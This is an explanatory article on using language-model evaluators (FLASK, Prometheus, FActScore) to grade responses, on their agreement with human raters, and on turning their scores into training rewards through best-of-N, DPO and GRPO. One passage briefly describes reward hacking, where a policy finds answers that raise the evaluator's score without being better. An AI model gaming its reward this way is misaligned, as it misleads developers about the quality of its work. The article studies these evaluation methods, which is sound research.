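# Fine-Grained Evaluation by Language Models: Agreement with Human Raters and Use as a Training Reward

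## What an evaluator model is and how its scores become rewards

Fine-grained evaluation uses one language model to grade what another writes. The grading model scores a response in several parts, for instance on accuracy and clarity separately, or statement by statement, instead of giving it one overall mark. Researchers have developed such methods since 2023 as a cheaper alternative to human raters, and have reported close agreement with human scores. Developers now also use these scores in training. A model produces answers, the grading model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

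Open-ended questions create the need for a grader of this kind. A short script can check a multiple-choice answer, but a request for advice on a dispute with a landlord has many good answers, which may share few words. Older automatic metrics compare words. ROUGE, a common one, counts the word sequences that a response shares with a reference answer, which is a good answer supplied for comparison. Its variant ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, even if other words come between them. A correct answer therefore scores low if its wording differs from the reference's, and a wrong answer can score high if it reuses the reference's phrasing. *FLASK* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared ROUGE-L with the ratings of ten human labellers on 200 instructions and found a correlation of 0.33, where 1 would mean that the metric and the labellers ranked the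 responses identically and 0 that the two rankings were unrelated.

Word overlap sometimes matches human judgment better than this. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, ROUGE had a correlation of 0.68 with the grades that blinded human reviewers gave to 45 solutions. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) found that conventional metrics beat language models at grading summaries of computer code. These results may be due to the fairly fixed vocabulary of both tasks. For long free-form text, the correlation is usually weak, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) describes the correlation between automatic metrics and human evaluation as "quite low".

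Human graders are slow and cost money. Ye and colleagues also note that human labellers are prone to fatigue on knowledge-heavy tasks, and that their own labellers tended to choose scores in the middle of the scale. Training involves too many answers for people to grade. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, had about 117,000 training prompts and sampled eight answers to each, so a single pass through the prompts requires more than 900,000 scores.

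### Evaluators and the scores they give

An evaluator, also called a judge, grader or verifier, is a language model that scores another model's response. It receives the prompt, the response and instructions, often with a rubric (a written set of criteria) and sometimes with a reference answer. Many evaluators write out their reasoning before they give a score.

An evaluator can score one response at a time, or it can compare two and name the better. Scoring n responses to a prompt takes n calls, while comparing every pair takes n(n − 1), because each pair has to go in twice with the order swapped (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*). For eight responses, that is 8 calls against 56. The swap offsets evaluators' tendency to favour a response for its position in the prompt. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*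 (2026) avoided the position problem by giving each response its own prompt, and Liu and colleagues relied mainly on single scores, from 0 to 9, because comparison takes more calls. Which format agrees better with people seems to depend on the evaluator. Gao and colleagues found that, for the same number of calls, single scores did slightly better with strong evaluators and comparison did much better with weaker ones.

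A holistic score is a single overall score for a response. Without a reference answer, such scores are often too coarse to distinguish a good response from a mediocre one. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 evaluators on 5,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response as labelled by OpenAI's GPT-4. On a scale of 1 to 5, the evaluator built on Llama 70B gave the preferred response a strictly higher score in only 50.1% of cases, and ties were very common. The evaluators were also inconsistent. When they rated the same response ten times, even the most stable ones gave their most frequent score only 70–80% of the time.

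Fine-grained evaluation breaks up the holistic score, and the literature uses the term in three senses. Evaluation by skill scores a response separately on abilities such as logical correctness or readability, as in FLASK. Evaluation by custom criterion uses a rubric written for the task, perhaps for a single prompt, as in Prometheus, a model trained for evaluation. Evaluation by unit of content splits the response into pieces and judges each one. FActScore, for example, uses atomic facts, which are short statements that each carry one piece of information. These kinds of evaluation can go wrong in different ways. A score for insightfulness is still a graded opinion about the whole response, whereas a verdict on an atomic fact can be checked against a source but leaves out everything about the response except its facts.

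### How to measure agreement with people

Agreement is how closely an evaluator's scores match those of human raters on the same responses. Different measures of agreement can give quite different impressions of the same evaluator. The table shows invented scores, out of ten, for five responses.

| Response | Human score | Evaluator score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 7 |
| D | 7 | 8 |
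| E | 9 | 9 |

Pearson correlation measures how close the five pairs of scores are to a straight line, and here it is 0.88. Spearman correlation is the same calculation on the ranks (worst, second worst and so on) instead of the scores. The evaluator's order matches the human's except that A and B are swapped, so Spearman is 0.90. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of responses that both raters put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Five responses make ten pairs, of which nine are in the same order and one is reversed, so tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.80. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in the right order, 90%. A tau of 0.80 and a pairwise accuracy of 90% are therefore the same result, which matters when comparing papers that report different measures.

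Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it depends on the scores themselves as well as their order. With disagreement measured by squared differences, alpha for the table is only 0.57, because the evaluator scores the weak responses much too high. F1 is for yes-or-no labels and is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the evaluator's passes that people also pass, and recall is the share of people's passes that the evaluator also passes. If a pass is 6 or more, people pass D and E while the evaluator passes everything except B, so precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67.

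If the evaluator had scored every response one point higher, Pearson, Spearman, tau and pairwise accuracy would not change, but alpha would drop to 0.31. The shift would matter a good deal to someone who reads a 7 as "good enough to publish", but it would make no difference to one widely used training method, described below.

### Whole models and single responses

Any of these measures can describe agreement on single answers (response-level) or on rankings of models (model-level). For model-level agreement, researchers combine an evaluator's verdicts on many answers into a ranking of models and compare it with a ranking from human votes. Very high agreement figures tend to be model-level. Gao and colleagues note that two popular automatic leaderboards, Alpaca Eval and Arena Hard, reach Spearman correlations of around 0.95 with Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers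 of two anonymous models.

A mediocre evaluator can still rank models well if its scores are averaged over many prompts. Suppose model X is better than model Y, and the evaluator has a 60% chance of scoring X higher on any given prompt. That is little better than a coin toss on one prompt, but over 100 prompts, X will score higher on most of them about 97% of the time if the errors are independent.

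That conclusion depends heavily on the independence assumption. In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) ranked 63 models with 48 evaluator set-ups. They point out that an evaluator may make few errors overall and still get a ranking wrong if the errors fall mostly on one model whose style it favours. They found that the better evaluators of single responses were not always the better rankers. Gao and colleagues found the same, and also that model-level agreement falls sharply when the models are close in quality.

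In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) measured agreement at both levels on the same 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among nine models. At the response level, Cohen's kappa with the human votes (the rate of matching verdicts, corrected for chance) ranged from 0.05 to 0.30 across five current evaluators. Kendall's tau with the human ranking ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest kappa, 0.30, and a tau of 0.89. Part of the low kappa is noise, since each comparison has only one user's vote. The ranking is also coarse because it covers only nine models. Even so, the tau of 0.89 gives little indication of how often that evaluator and a given voter pick the same answer.

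The response level is the relevant one for training, because the scores determine which of several answers from the same model to reinforce. Random errors partly cancel over thousands of training prompts, much as they do in a ranking, but errors that consistently favour the same feature, such as length, do not.

### From scores to rewards

The model being trained is called the policy, and the reward is the number that training pushes it to increase. A fine-grained evaluation usually has to be reduced to one number before it can serve as the reward. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward for a rubric as a weighted sum, r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ, where each s is the score on one criterion and each w is its weight. For example, a rubric for a medical question might give two points for the correct dose, one for naming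 the side effects and one for plain language. An answer with only the right dose earns 2, and so does an answer with the wrong dose that names the side effects in plain language. Because the policy learns only from the total, it loses the breakdown that made the evaluation informative, and only the choice of weights still reflects the separate criteria.

There are three common ways to use the resulting score. Suppose the policy produces four answers to one prompt, and the evaluator scores them 4, 6, 7 and 7.

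Best-of-N sampling is the simplest method. The developer draws N answers, here four, and keeps the one with the highest score, here either of the two that scored 7. The policy does not change, because the evaluator only filters its output. An evaluator that can only compare answers also works. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes a procedure that compares the current best answer with each remaining candidate in turn, which takes N − 1 comparisons. A developer can also train the policy on the selected answers, which is called rejection sampling.

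Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from pairs. The developer takes a high-scoring answer as preferred and a low-scoring one as rejected, say a 7 and the 4, and trains the policy to widen the gap in probability between them. For a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋ the loss, which training makes as small as possible, is

−log σ( β [ log(π(y₊)/π_ref(y₊)) − log(π(y₋)/π_ref(y₋)) ] ).

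Here π(y) is the probability that the policy gives to an answer, and π_ref(y) is the probability under a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to departures from the reference model. The loss falls when the policy raises the probability of y₊, relative to the reference model, by more than it raises that of y₋. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, presents it as a way to learn from preferences without reinforcement learning. The evaluator is used only to create the pairs, which don't record the difference between the two scores, so a 7 against a 4 and a 7 against a 6 produce the same kind of label.

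Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), is a form of reinforcement learning and keeps the evaluator at work throughout. At every step the policy produces a group of answers to each prompt, the evaluator scores them, and each answer receives an advantage, which says how far it stands above or below its own group:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.

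The four answers' scores have a mean of 6. Their squared distances from the mean are 4, 0, 1 and 1, which average 1.5, so the standard deviation is the square root of 1.5, or about 1.22.

| Answer | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −2 | −1.63 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | +1 | +0.82 |
| 4 | 7 | +1 | +0.82 |

Some programs divide the sum of squares by three instead of four, which gives advantages of −1.41, 0, 0.71 and 0.71. Each token (a word or part of a word) is assigned the advantage of the whole answer. The update makes the tokens of answers 3 and 4 more probable and those of answer 1 less probable, with a limit on how far one update can go. The original method also penalizes drifting away from a reference model, but Liu and colleagues left this penalty out by default because they saw no benefit from it.

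Only differences within the group matter. If the evaluator had scored the same answers 1, 3, 4 and 4, the advantages would be identical, so the uniform extra point that lowered Krippendorff's alpha above would do no harm here. The overall scale of the differences doesn't matter either. Scores of 5.8, 6.0, 6.1 and 6.1 give the same advantages again, so a gap of 0.3, which may be only noise in the evaluator, affects the policy as much as a gap of 3. Fractional scores like these occur when the reward is an average, as in the work of Liu and colleagues, who averaged the possible scores from 0 to 9, weighted by the probability the evaluator gave to each. If all four scores are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. (Programs add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) explains.) The many ties among holistic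 scores are therefore a practical problem for GRPO.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation also gives larger advantages to prompts on which nearly all answers succeed or nearly all fail. With pass-or-fail scores, one failure among four answers receives −1.73, while each failure in an even split receives −1. A single mistaken verdict by the evaluator in an otherwise uniform group therefore has a large effect on training.

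An evaluator's published correlation with human raters may reveal little about how well its scores work as a training reward. If the rated responses answer different prompts, much of the correlation can come from distinguishing prompts that models handle well from those they handle badly, and GRPO removes that part by subtracting each prompt's average score. The rated responses are also fixed, whereas a policy in training keeps producing new ones and may find answers that raise the score without being any better, which researchers call reward hacking. Early evidence suggests that an evaluator's performance on fixed responses can differ from its performance in training. Liu and colleagues report that their evaluators' agreement on a fixed test set did not accurately reflect how useful they were in training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a scorer which ranks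 every answer correctly is always optimal for best-of-N but can do worse than a less accurate one in reinforcement learning. So when an evaluator agrees with people on a fixed set of responses, does a policy trained on its scores also produce answers that people rate as better?

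## How FLASK, Prometheus and FActScore score a response

Whether an evaluator's scores work as a reward depends partly on how the evaluator arrives at them. FLASK, Prometheus and FActScore do so quite differently, and a short example makes the differences easier to follow. Suppose someone asks a model for a biography of Ilse Marant, an invented engineer, and the model writes:

Ilse Marant was a Belgian engineer, born in 1921. She designed the Corvel Bridge, which opened in 1961. She won the Halden Medal in 1963.

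Suppose also that an encyclopaedia article on Marant confirms all of this except the opening date, which it gives as 1957. The article adds that engineers across Europe copied the bridge's design.

### Scoring by skill

FLASK consists of a set of test instructions and a procedure for grading the answers. Different instructions require different skills, such as sound logic for a geometry problem or originality for a poem, so an overall score gives little information about where a model is weak. Ye and colleagues therefore defined four broad abilities and divided them into 12 skills.

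| Ability | Skill | What the evaluator judges |
|---|---|---|
| Logical thinking | Logical robustness | Whether the reasoning is free of contradictions and covers unusual cases |
| | Logical correctness | Whether the final answer is right, if there is only one right answer |
| | Logical efficiency | Whether the reasoning avoids redundant steps |
| Background knowledge | Factuality | Whether the information is accurate, relevant and backed by evidence |
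| | Commonsense understanding | Whether the response gets everyday facts about the world right |
| Problem handling | Comprehension | Whether the response meets the stated and unstated requirements |
| | Insightfulness | Whether the response is original |
| | Completeness | Whether the explanation has enough breadth and detail |
| | Metacognition | Whether the response admits uncertainty and the model's own limits |
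| User alignment | Readability | Whether the response is well organised and coherent |
| | Conciseness | Whether the response leaves out unnecessary information |
| | Harmlessness | Whether the response avoids bias and considers risks to safety |

FLASK's 1,740 instructions come from 122 English datasets, although an appendix counts 1,700 from 120. About two-fifths are general chatbot requests from four large collections. The others include chess puzzles, financial arithmetic and questions about whether an act is morally permissible. Every instruction has a reference answer. If the original dataset had none, the researchers used an answer written by GPT-4. GPT-4 was also their main evaluator, so on those instructions it compares other models' responses with its own. Ye and colleagues report that in early trials GPT-4 used the reference answer but did not rely on it completely.

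Few instructions call for all 12 skills, so GPT-4 first chooses the three most relevant. Its prompt contains the instruction, the reference answer and the 12 definitions. At first the researchers set no limit, and GPT-4 assigned skills such as readability and comprehension to most instructions. With a limit of three, it leaves out readability for a logic problem but keeps it for a task such as writing a LinkedIn summary. The researchers also shuffled the definitions each time, because their order affected GPT-4's choice. The three skills are assigned to the instruction, so the same rubrics apply to every model's answer.

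GPT-4 also assigns each instruction to one of ten domains, such as health or coding, and to one of five difficulty levels. Difficulty depends on the knowledge the instruction requires, from "simple lifestyle knowledge" at level 1 to expert knowledge at level 5. The ten human labellers also checked GPT-4's labels on their 200 instructions and accepted 95% of the skills and 81% of the domains. This is a fairly weak test of the skill labels because the labellers could reject a skill as irrelevant but didn't choose three skills of their own, so the acceptance rate doesn't measure how often GPT-4 missed a more important one.

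The evaluator receives the instruction, the reference answer, the response and the rubrics for the three skills. Each rubric describes what a response needs to earn each score from 1 to 5. The evaluator comments on every skill before writing the scores. Because a language model generates each token based on the text before it, the comments can influence the scores. Agreement with human raters fell when Ye and colleagues left the comments out. A query to GPT-4 cost about $0.06 and took around two seconds, while a human labeller cost $1.30 and took more than four minutes.

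The prompt also instructs the evaluator to score each skill independently, so that a badly organised answer, for example, does not lose marks for accuracy. Nothing else in the procedure enforces this. The evaluator writes all three comments and scores in one reply, so what it writes about one skill may well affect how it scores the next.

Ye and colleagues wrote the 12 rubrics by hand, and some of the wording has odd consequences. The top score for factuality requires reliable evidence or citations, so an accurate biography without sources should not get a 5. The top score for harmlessness requires an explicit statement of the risks in the instruction, which would look strange in an answer to a harmless request. The rubrics can also conflict, since an extra paragraph of examples may raise the completeness score and lower the conciseness score. The effect on the response's total then depends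 on which of the two skills GPT-4 chose for that instruction.

For the Marant biography, GPT-4 might choose factuality, comprehension and completeness. Under factuality, the evaluator would comment on the wrong opening date and the lack of sources, and a score of 3 would fit the rubric's description of a generally accurate response with minor inaccuracies. Comprehension could get a 5, because the text is a biography of the right person. Completeness might get only a 2, because the text has almost no detail about her work. The output would be three comments followed by the scores 3, 5 and 2.

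General rubrics are less useful for very specialised questions. A description of "minor errors" doesn't help much in grading a chess puzzle where the task is to find the one move that gives checkmate. Ye and colleagues therefore made FLASK-Hard, a subset of 89 expert-level instructions, each with its own checklist. GPT-4 wrote up to five subquestions per instruction, each linked to one of the chosen skills, and the researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant ones. For the chess puzzle, a subquestion might be whether the proposed move is legal.

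The evaluator scores each checklist subquestion from 1 to 5 instead of answering yes or no. A response that satisfies the subquestion about as well as the reference answer gets a 4, and only a better one gets a 5. Models scored lower overall under the checklists than under the general rubrics. The researchers limited the checklists to FLASK-Hard because writing and checking them takes extra work. These prompt-specific rubrics are similar to what developers now use as a reward.

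Ye and colleagues aggregate FLASK scores across many responses by skill, domain and difficulty to profile each model. A developer might learn from the profile that a model writes readable answers but makes mistakes in mathematics. FLASK has no rule for combining the scores of a single response.

### Scoring on a custom criterion

FLASK's twelve skills don't cover everything people want to measure. A company might want to know whether an email is formal enough to send to a manager, or whether a child could understand an explanation. GPT-4 can grade on such criteria if the prompt describes them, but Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) argued in *PROMETHEUS* that its results are hard to reproduce, because its owner can change the model at any time, and that outside researchers cannot inspect it. They also estimated that using GPT-4 to evaluate four models in four sizes each on 1,000 prompts could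 cost over $2,000. They therefore trained Prometheus, an open model that grades a response on whatever criterion the user writes.

Training Prometheus required many graded responses, each with a rubric. The researchers created a dataset of these, the Feedback Collection, in four steps.

1. They wrote 50 rubrics by hand, each with a criterion and a description of every score from 1 to 5.
2. They gave GPT-4 four of these rubrics at a time as examples and asked it to invent another. GPT-4 also paraphrased the new rubrics, so that Prometheus would learn to handle the same criterion in different words. After ten rounds there were 1,000 rubrics.
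3. For each rubric, GPT-4 wrote 20 instructions for which the criterion matters, since a rubric about formality is no use for a maths problem. It also wrote a reference answer to each of these 20,000 instructions.
4. For each instruction, GPT-4 wrote five responses, one for each score from 1 to 5, and feedback that explains the score. This produced 100,000 responses with feedback, 20,000 at each score.

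In the last step, GPT-4 wrote a response to match a score it had been given, rather than scoring an existing response. For a score of 2, for example, it received the rubric and the reference answer, with instructions to write a response that would get a 2 and feedback explaining why.

Starting from the score let the researchers control the data. The scores of ordinary responses tend to be very unevenly distributed. When Kim and colleagues prepared a comparison training set from FLASK's data, so many of the 67,500 responses had a score of 5 that only 30,000 were left after they balanced the number of responses at each score. An evaluator trained on the uneven set might learn to favour a 5 whatever the response. GPT-4 also had to give each response the same number of sentences as the reference answer. Otherwise the good responses might have been longer than the bad ones, and Prometheus could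 have learned to reward length.

The drawback is that each score in the dataset is the one GPT-4 was aiming for. If it aimed for a 2 but produced a response that most readers would give a 3, the label is still 2. A deliberately bad response may also differ from one that a weaker model gets wrong by accident. Prometheus therefore learned from rather artificial examples, and its performance on real responses needs separate testing.

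Kim and colleagues used the dataset to fine-tune two of Meta's open chat models, the versions of Llama-2-Chat with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each example has four inputs:

- the instruction
- the response to grade
- a rubric with one criterion and a description of each score from 1 to 5
- a reference answer that would earn a 5.

The model learns to write feedback and then give a whole-number score from 1 to 5. FLASK also puts the explanation before the score. Training makes the model more likely to produce GPT-4's feedback and score when given the four inputs. The researchers excluded the inputs from the training loss because the model graded poorly when it also had to learn to predict the instruction.

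A fixed marker between the feedback and the score lets a program find the number. Without the fine-tuning, the Llama models often did not follow the required format, so the researchers had to write extra rules to extract their scores. Prometheus generates its output with some randomness because Kim and colleagues found that the feedback was not meaningful without it, so it may give the same response a 3 on one run and a 4 on another.

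The reference answer is meant to make grading easier. An evaluator given only an instruction and a response has to work out which qualities matter, what a good answer would contain, and how far the response falls short. The rubric specifies the qualities that matter, and the reference answer shows what a good answer contains. The reference answer is especially useful for a small model, which might not be able to solve the problem it is grading. When the researchers removed parts of the training material one at a time, removing the reference answer reduced agreement with GPT-4's scores the most.

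The user has to supply the reference answer, however. A test set of 80 prompts needs only 80 reference answers, but a training run as large as Liu and colleagues' would need about 117,000. A reference answer also shows only one way to respond well. This hardly matters for an arithmetic problem, but an evaluator given a reference poem might undervalue a good poem in a different style.

To grade the Marant biography with Prometheus, the user has to choose a criterion. Suppose it is "Does the biography explain why its subject is notable?", and the reference answer describes how other engineers copied her bridge. Prometheus might write that the response names an important project and an award but does not explain what was special about either, and give it a 3. The wrong opening date would probably not affect the score, because the criterion does not cover accuracy. To grade accuracy as well,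 the user would need another rubric and another run.

Prometheus 2, released in 2024, can also compare two responses and choose the better one. Its developers trained one copy of a model to score single responses and another to compare pairs, then merged their weights into one evaluator. They also replaced Llama 2 with newer open models, Mistral 7B and the larger Mixtral 8x7B. Users can still write their own criteria for both kinds of grading.

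### Scoring by atomic fact

A factuality score of 3 from FLASK does not show which statements are wrong, although the comments may mention some of them. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) breaks a response into atomic facts, which each contain one piece of information. It then looks up every fact in a source such as Wikipedia and calculates the percentage that the source supports.

Whole sentences are too large a unit for checking facts. In biographies by ChatGPT, a sentence contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. For example, "She designed the Corvel Bridge, which opened in 1961" names the correct designer but gives the wrong date. A grader who has to accept or reject the whole sentence will either overlook the wrong date or give no credit for the correct designer.

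For a response y, let A be the list of its atomic facts, |A| the number of facts in the list and C the knowledge source. The score of the response is

f(y) = (1/|A|) × Σ 1[C supports a],

where the sum runs over every fact a in A, and the term in the sum is 1 if C supports the fact and 0 if it doesn't. The FActScore of a model M is the average over a set of prompts x:

FActScore(M) = E[ f(M(x)) | M responds to x ].

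The condition after the vertical bar means the average leaves out prompts that the model declines to answer. A model that gets 80% of its facts right has a FActScore of 80% whether it answers half the prompts or all of them.

FActScore's definition rests on three assumptions, one of which is that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact. Min and colleagues tested the method on biographies because they mostly contain specific, checkable claims, but two annotators still disagreed about whether the actor Chadwick Boseman was a producer. Wikipedia did not describe him as one, but he had produced a music video. Claims about someone's influence or character would cause more disagreement.

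Another assumption is that all facts matter equally. In the Marant biography, getting her profession wrong would lower the score as much as getting the bridge's opening date wrong. In a medical answer, a wrong dose would count the same as a wrong year for the drug's approval.

The remaining assumption is that the information in the source does not conflict or overlap. Wikipedia mostly satisfies this, but Min and colleagues found exceptions. One article gave two starting years for an ambassador's term, one in the text and the other in a table.

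FActScore measures whether a particular source supports a statement, which is close to measuring truth only if the source also covers the subject well. A true statement that the source doesn't contain counts as unsupported. To see how often this happens, the researchers searched the rest of the web for 30 unsupported statements from ChatGPT's biographies of little-known people, and found that three were true.

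#### Splitting the response

Human annotators can do the whole procedure by hand, but it cost Min and colleagues about $4 per biography. They also built an automatic version. It first splits the response into sentences, then sends each one to InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, with a prompt containing eight examples of sentences already broken into facts.

The resulting facts often overlap. For example, the prompt breaks a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins into facts that include that he was the Command Module Pilot, that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11, and that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969. A response with this sentence gains credit three times if the source confirms his role on the mission, and would lose it three times if he had not been the pilot at all. Some claims therefore count more than others, even though the formula weights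 all facts equally.

Splitting a sentence into facts can also change its meaning. Another example in the prompt describes Collins as the back-up pilot for the Gemini 7 mission, but the list of facts includes "He served as the Command Module Pilot", which is not in the sentence. Human experts who revised InstructGPT's lists split facts further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%. Min and colleagues still found the automatic lists close enough to human ones to use without revision.

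#### Checking the facts

An evaluator then decides whether the source supports each fact. FActScore uses two models for this, ChatGPT and Inst-LLAMA (a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA), and compares four ways of checking.

In the **no-context** variant, the evaluator receives only the fact and the question "True or False?". The verdict is whichever of the two words has the higher probability. ChatGPT did not provide these probabilities, so the researchers looked for "True" or "False" in its reply. The evaluator relies entirely on what it learned in training, which is little for obscure people.

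In the **retrieval plus model** variant, a search system finds five passages of up to 256 tokens each on the person's Wikipedia page, and the prompt places them before the fact and the question. The passages help considerably, but they sometimes lack the necessary evidence. For instance, a checker may have to read the whole page to establish that an actor did not appear in a certain film. Missing evidence accounted for 70% of a sample of 30 errors that ChatGPT made with this variant.

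The **nonparametric probability** method hides each token of the fact in turn and estimates how likely that token is to fill the gap, rather than asking a model for a verdict. The estimates come from a language model that matches the gap to phrases in a collection of texts. The method averages these probabilities and counts the fact as supported if the average is above a threshold, which Min and colleagues set at 0.3. For "Marant was Belgian", the word "Belgian" should get a high probability if the texts describe her that way.

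One version of FActScore combines two methods, retrieval plus a language model and nonparametric probability, and counts a fact as supported only if both accept it. In one case from the paper, the language model accepted the false statement that the architect Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, even when given Wikipedia passages, apparently because of his name. The nonparametric method rejected the statement based on a passage that calls him a Canadian architect.

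The combined variant can never accept more facts than retrieval plus a model alone, so it helps when the evaluator accepts too many false facts, but it can also reject true ones. The variant closest to the human scores differed depending on which model wrote the biographies. Min and colleagues recommend running two variants and reporting how well they agree.

Human annotators had a third label, "irrelevant", for facts that have nothing to do with the prompt or that depend on an earlier false statement. The published scores treat these facts like unsupported ones, counting them in the total but not as supported. The automatic version labels facts only as supported or unsupported.

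For the Marant biography, with the invented encyclopaedia article as the source, the output could look like this:

| Atomic fact | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Ilse Marant was Belgian. | Supported |
| Ilse Marant was an engineer. | Supported |
| Ilse Marant was born in 1921. | Supported |
| Ilse Marant designed the Corvel Bridge. | Supported |
| The Corvel Bridge opened in 1961. | Not supported |
| Ilse Marant won the Halden Medal. | Supported |
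| Ilse Marant won the Halden Medal in 1963. | Supported |

Six of the seven facts have support, so the score is 6/7, or about 86%. If InstructGPT had combined the medal and its year into one fact, the score would be 5/6, or 83%, for the same text.

#### Precision without recall

FActScore measures precision, which is the share of the facts in a response that the source supports. It does not measure recall, the share of the facts a good response should contain that appear in it. Because the formula counts only facts in the response, it does not penalize a biography for leaving out the most important event in the person's life.

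Min and colleagues describe a short biography of Mary I of England. Its statements are accurate, but it says she lost her place in the line of succession without explaining how she regained it and became queen. FActScore does not reflect this gap. They also found that two open models, Alpaca 13B and Vicuna 13B, had very similar FActScores, even though Vicuna's biographies contained about 51 facts and Alpaca's about 17.

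Recall is harder to measure because it requires a list of the facts a response should have included. A Wikipedia article cannot serve as that list, since a good short biography leaves most of the article out. Someone would have to decide which facts are essential, and the method's assumptions are meant to avoid that kind of judgment. Min and colleagues left recall for later work and recommended reporting every FActScore alongside the share of prompts the model declined to answer and the average number of facts per response.

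### Reducing each result to one number

The three methods need different amounts of work to produce the single number that training requires. Prometheus already gives a single score for its criterion. FActScore's formula turns the list of verdicts into a fraction. With FLASK, a developer has to combine the three skill scores, most simply by averaging them. For the Marant biography, the average is (3 + 5 + 2)/3, or 3.33. Answers to the same prompt are scored on the same three skills, so their averages are at least comparable.

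The scoring method can determine which of two answers the training reinforces. Suppose the policy also produces a much shorter biography: "Ilse Marant was a Belgian engineer." The table compares the two biographies. The FLASK and Prometheus scores are invented but follow the wording of the rubrics.

| Method | Output for the original biography | Reward for the original | Reward for the short version |
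|---|---|---|---|
| FLASK | Comments and scores: factuality 3, comprehension 5, completeness 2 | 3.33 out of 5 | 2.67 out of 5 (scores of 4, 3 and 1) |
| Prometheus | Feedback and a score on whether the text explains why she is notable | 3 out of 5 | 1 out of 5 |
| FActScore | Seven facts, six of them supported | 0.86 | 1.00 (two facts, both supported) |

Training would make the original biography more likely if the evaluator were FLASK or Prometheus, and the single sentence more likely if it were FActScore. Correcting the opening date to 1957 would raise the original's FActScore to 1.00, tying it with the single sentence. The same correction might raise FLASK's factuality score to 4 and its average to 3.67, but the Prometheus score would stay at 3 because its criterion does not cover dates.

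The methods also differ in how finely they can separate similar answers. Prometheus has only five possible scores, so several answers to the same prompt will often tie, which is a drawback for GRPO. The average of three FLASK scores has 13 possible values, and FActScore has even more when the answers contain different numbers of facts. Kim and colleagues tested whether Prometheus could choose the better of two responses. When the responses tied, they had it score both again, sampling randomly as usual, until one scored higher. This always produces a winner, but the choice is nearly random when Prometheus rates the two responses about equally.

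The three methods also differ in how many model calls they need. Once GPT-4 has chosen the three skills for a response, FLASK scores them all in one call to the evaluator. Prometheus needs one call per criterion. FActScore needs one call per sentence to split it into facts and another per fact to check it. A typical ChatGPT biography in the study by Min and colleagues had about 8 sentences and 35 facts, so it would need about 43 calls. Scoring answers of that length for one pass through the training data used by Liu and colleagues would take about 40 million calls with FActScore, compared with fewer than a million with FLASK or with Prometheus using a single criterion.

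## The original comparisons with human raters

FLASK, Prometheus and FActScore each compared their method with human raters in 2023. The best-known results are correlations of 0.680 for FLASK and 0.897 for Prometheus, and an error rate below 2% for FActScore. These figures measure different things, and all come from evaluators that are now old, such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

### Scores by skill

Ye and colleagues drew 200 instructions at random from FLASK's test set and collected answers from four models: GPT-3.5, Google's Bard, Vicuna 13B and Alpaca 13B. Their ten labellers studied subjects such as mathematics, economics and chemistry at KAIST, a South Korean university. Three of them graded the answers to each instruction without knowing which model had written each answer. They used the same skill rubrics and reference answers as the evaluator. With four answers per instruction and three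 skills per answer, the comparison covers up to 2,400 skill scores.

The researchers also had each evaluator give every answer a single overall score, again with the reference answer. To compare this score with the human skill scores, they used it as the score for each of the three skills. The table shows the correlations with the labellers' scores. The last three rows show the results when they removed one part of the FLASK prompt.

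| Evaluator and method | Spearman | Kendall's tau | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, one overall score | 0.360 | 0.267 | 0.450 |
| GPT-3.5, skill scores | 0.424 | 0.330 | 0.449 |
| Claude, one overall score | 0.352 | 0.264 | 0.391 |
| Claude, skill scores | 0.432 | 0.334 | 0.458 |
| GPT-4, one overall score | 0.641 | 0.495 | 0.673 |
| GPT-4, skill scores | 0.680 | 0.541 | 0.732 |
| GPT-4, skill scores without the rubrics | 0.646 | 0.512 | 0.696 |
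| GPT-4, skill scores without written comments | 0.634 | 0.523 | 0.683 |
| GPT-4, skill scores without the reference answer | 0.516 | 0.429 | 0.566 |

Skill scores had a higher Spearman correlation with the labellers' scores than the overall score did for all three evaluators, although the Pearson correlation did not improve with GPT-3.5. The overall score was at a disadvantage because it was copied to every skill. If the labellers gave an answer 5 for readability and 2 for logical correctness, the copied score had to be wrong about at least one of them. The result therefore shows that the evaluators picked up some of the differences people saw between skills. It does not show whether the average of the skill scores would match a person's overall opinion better than a single score does, which a developer would need to know before using the average as a reward. The labellers gave no overall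 ratings that could settle this.

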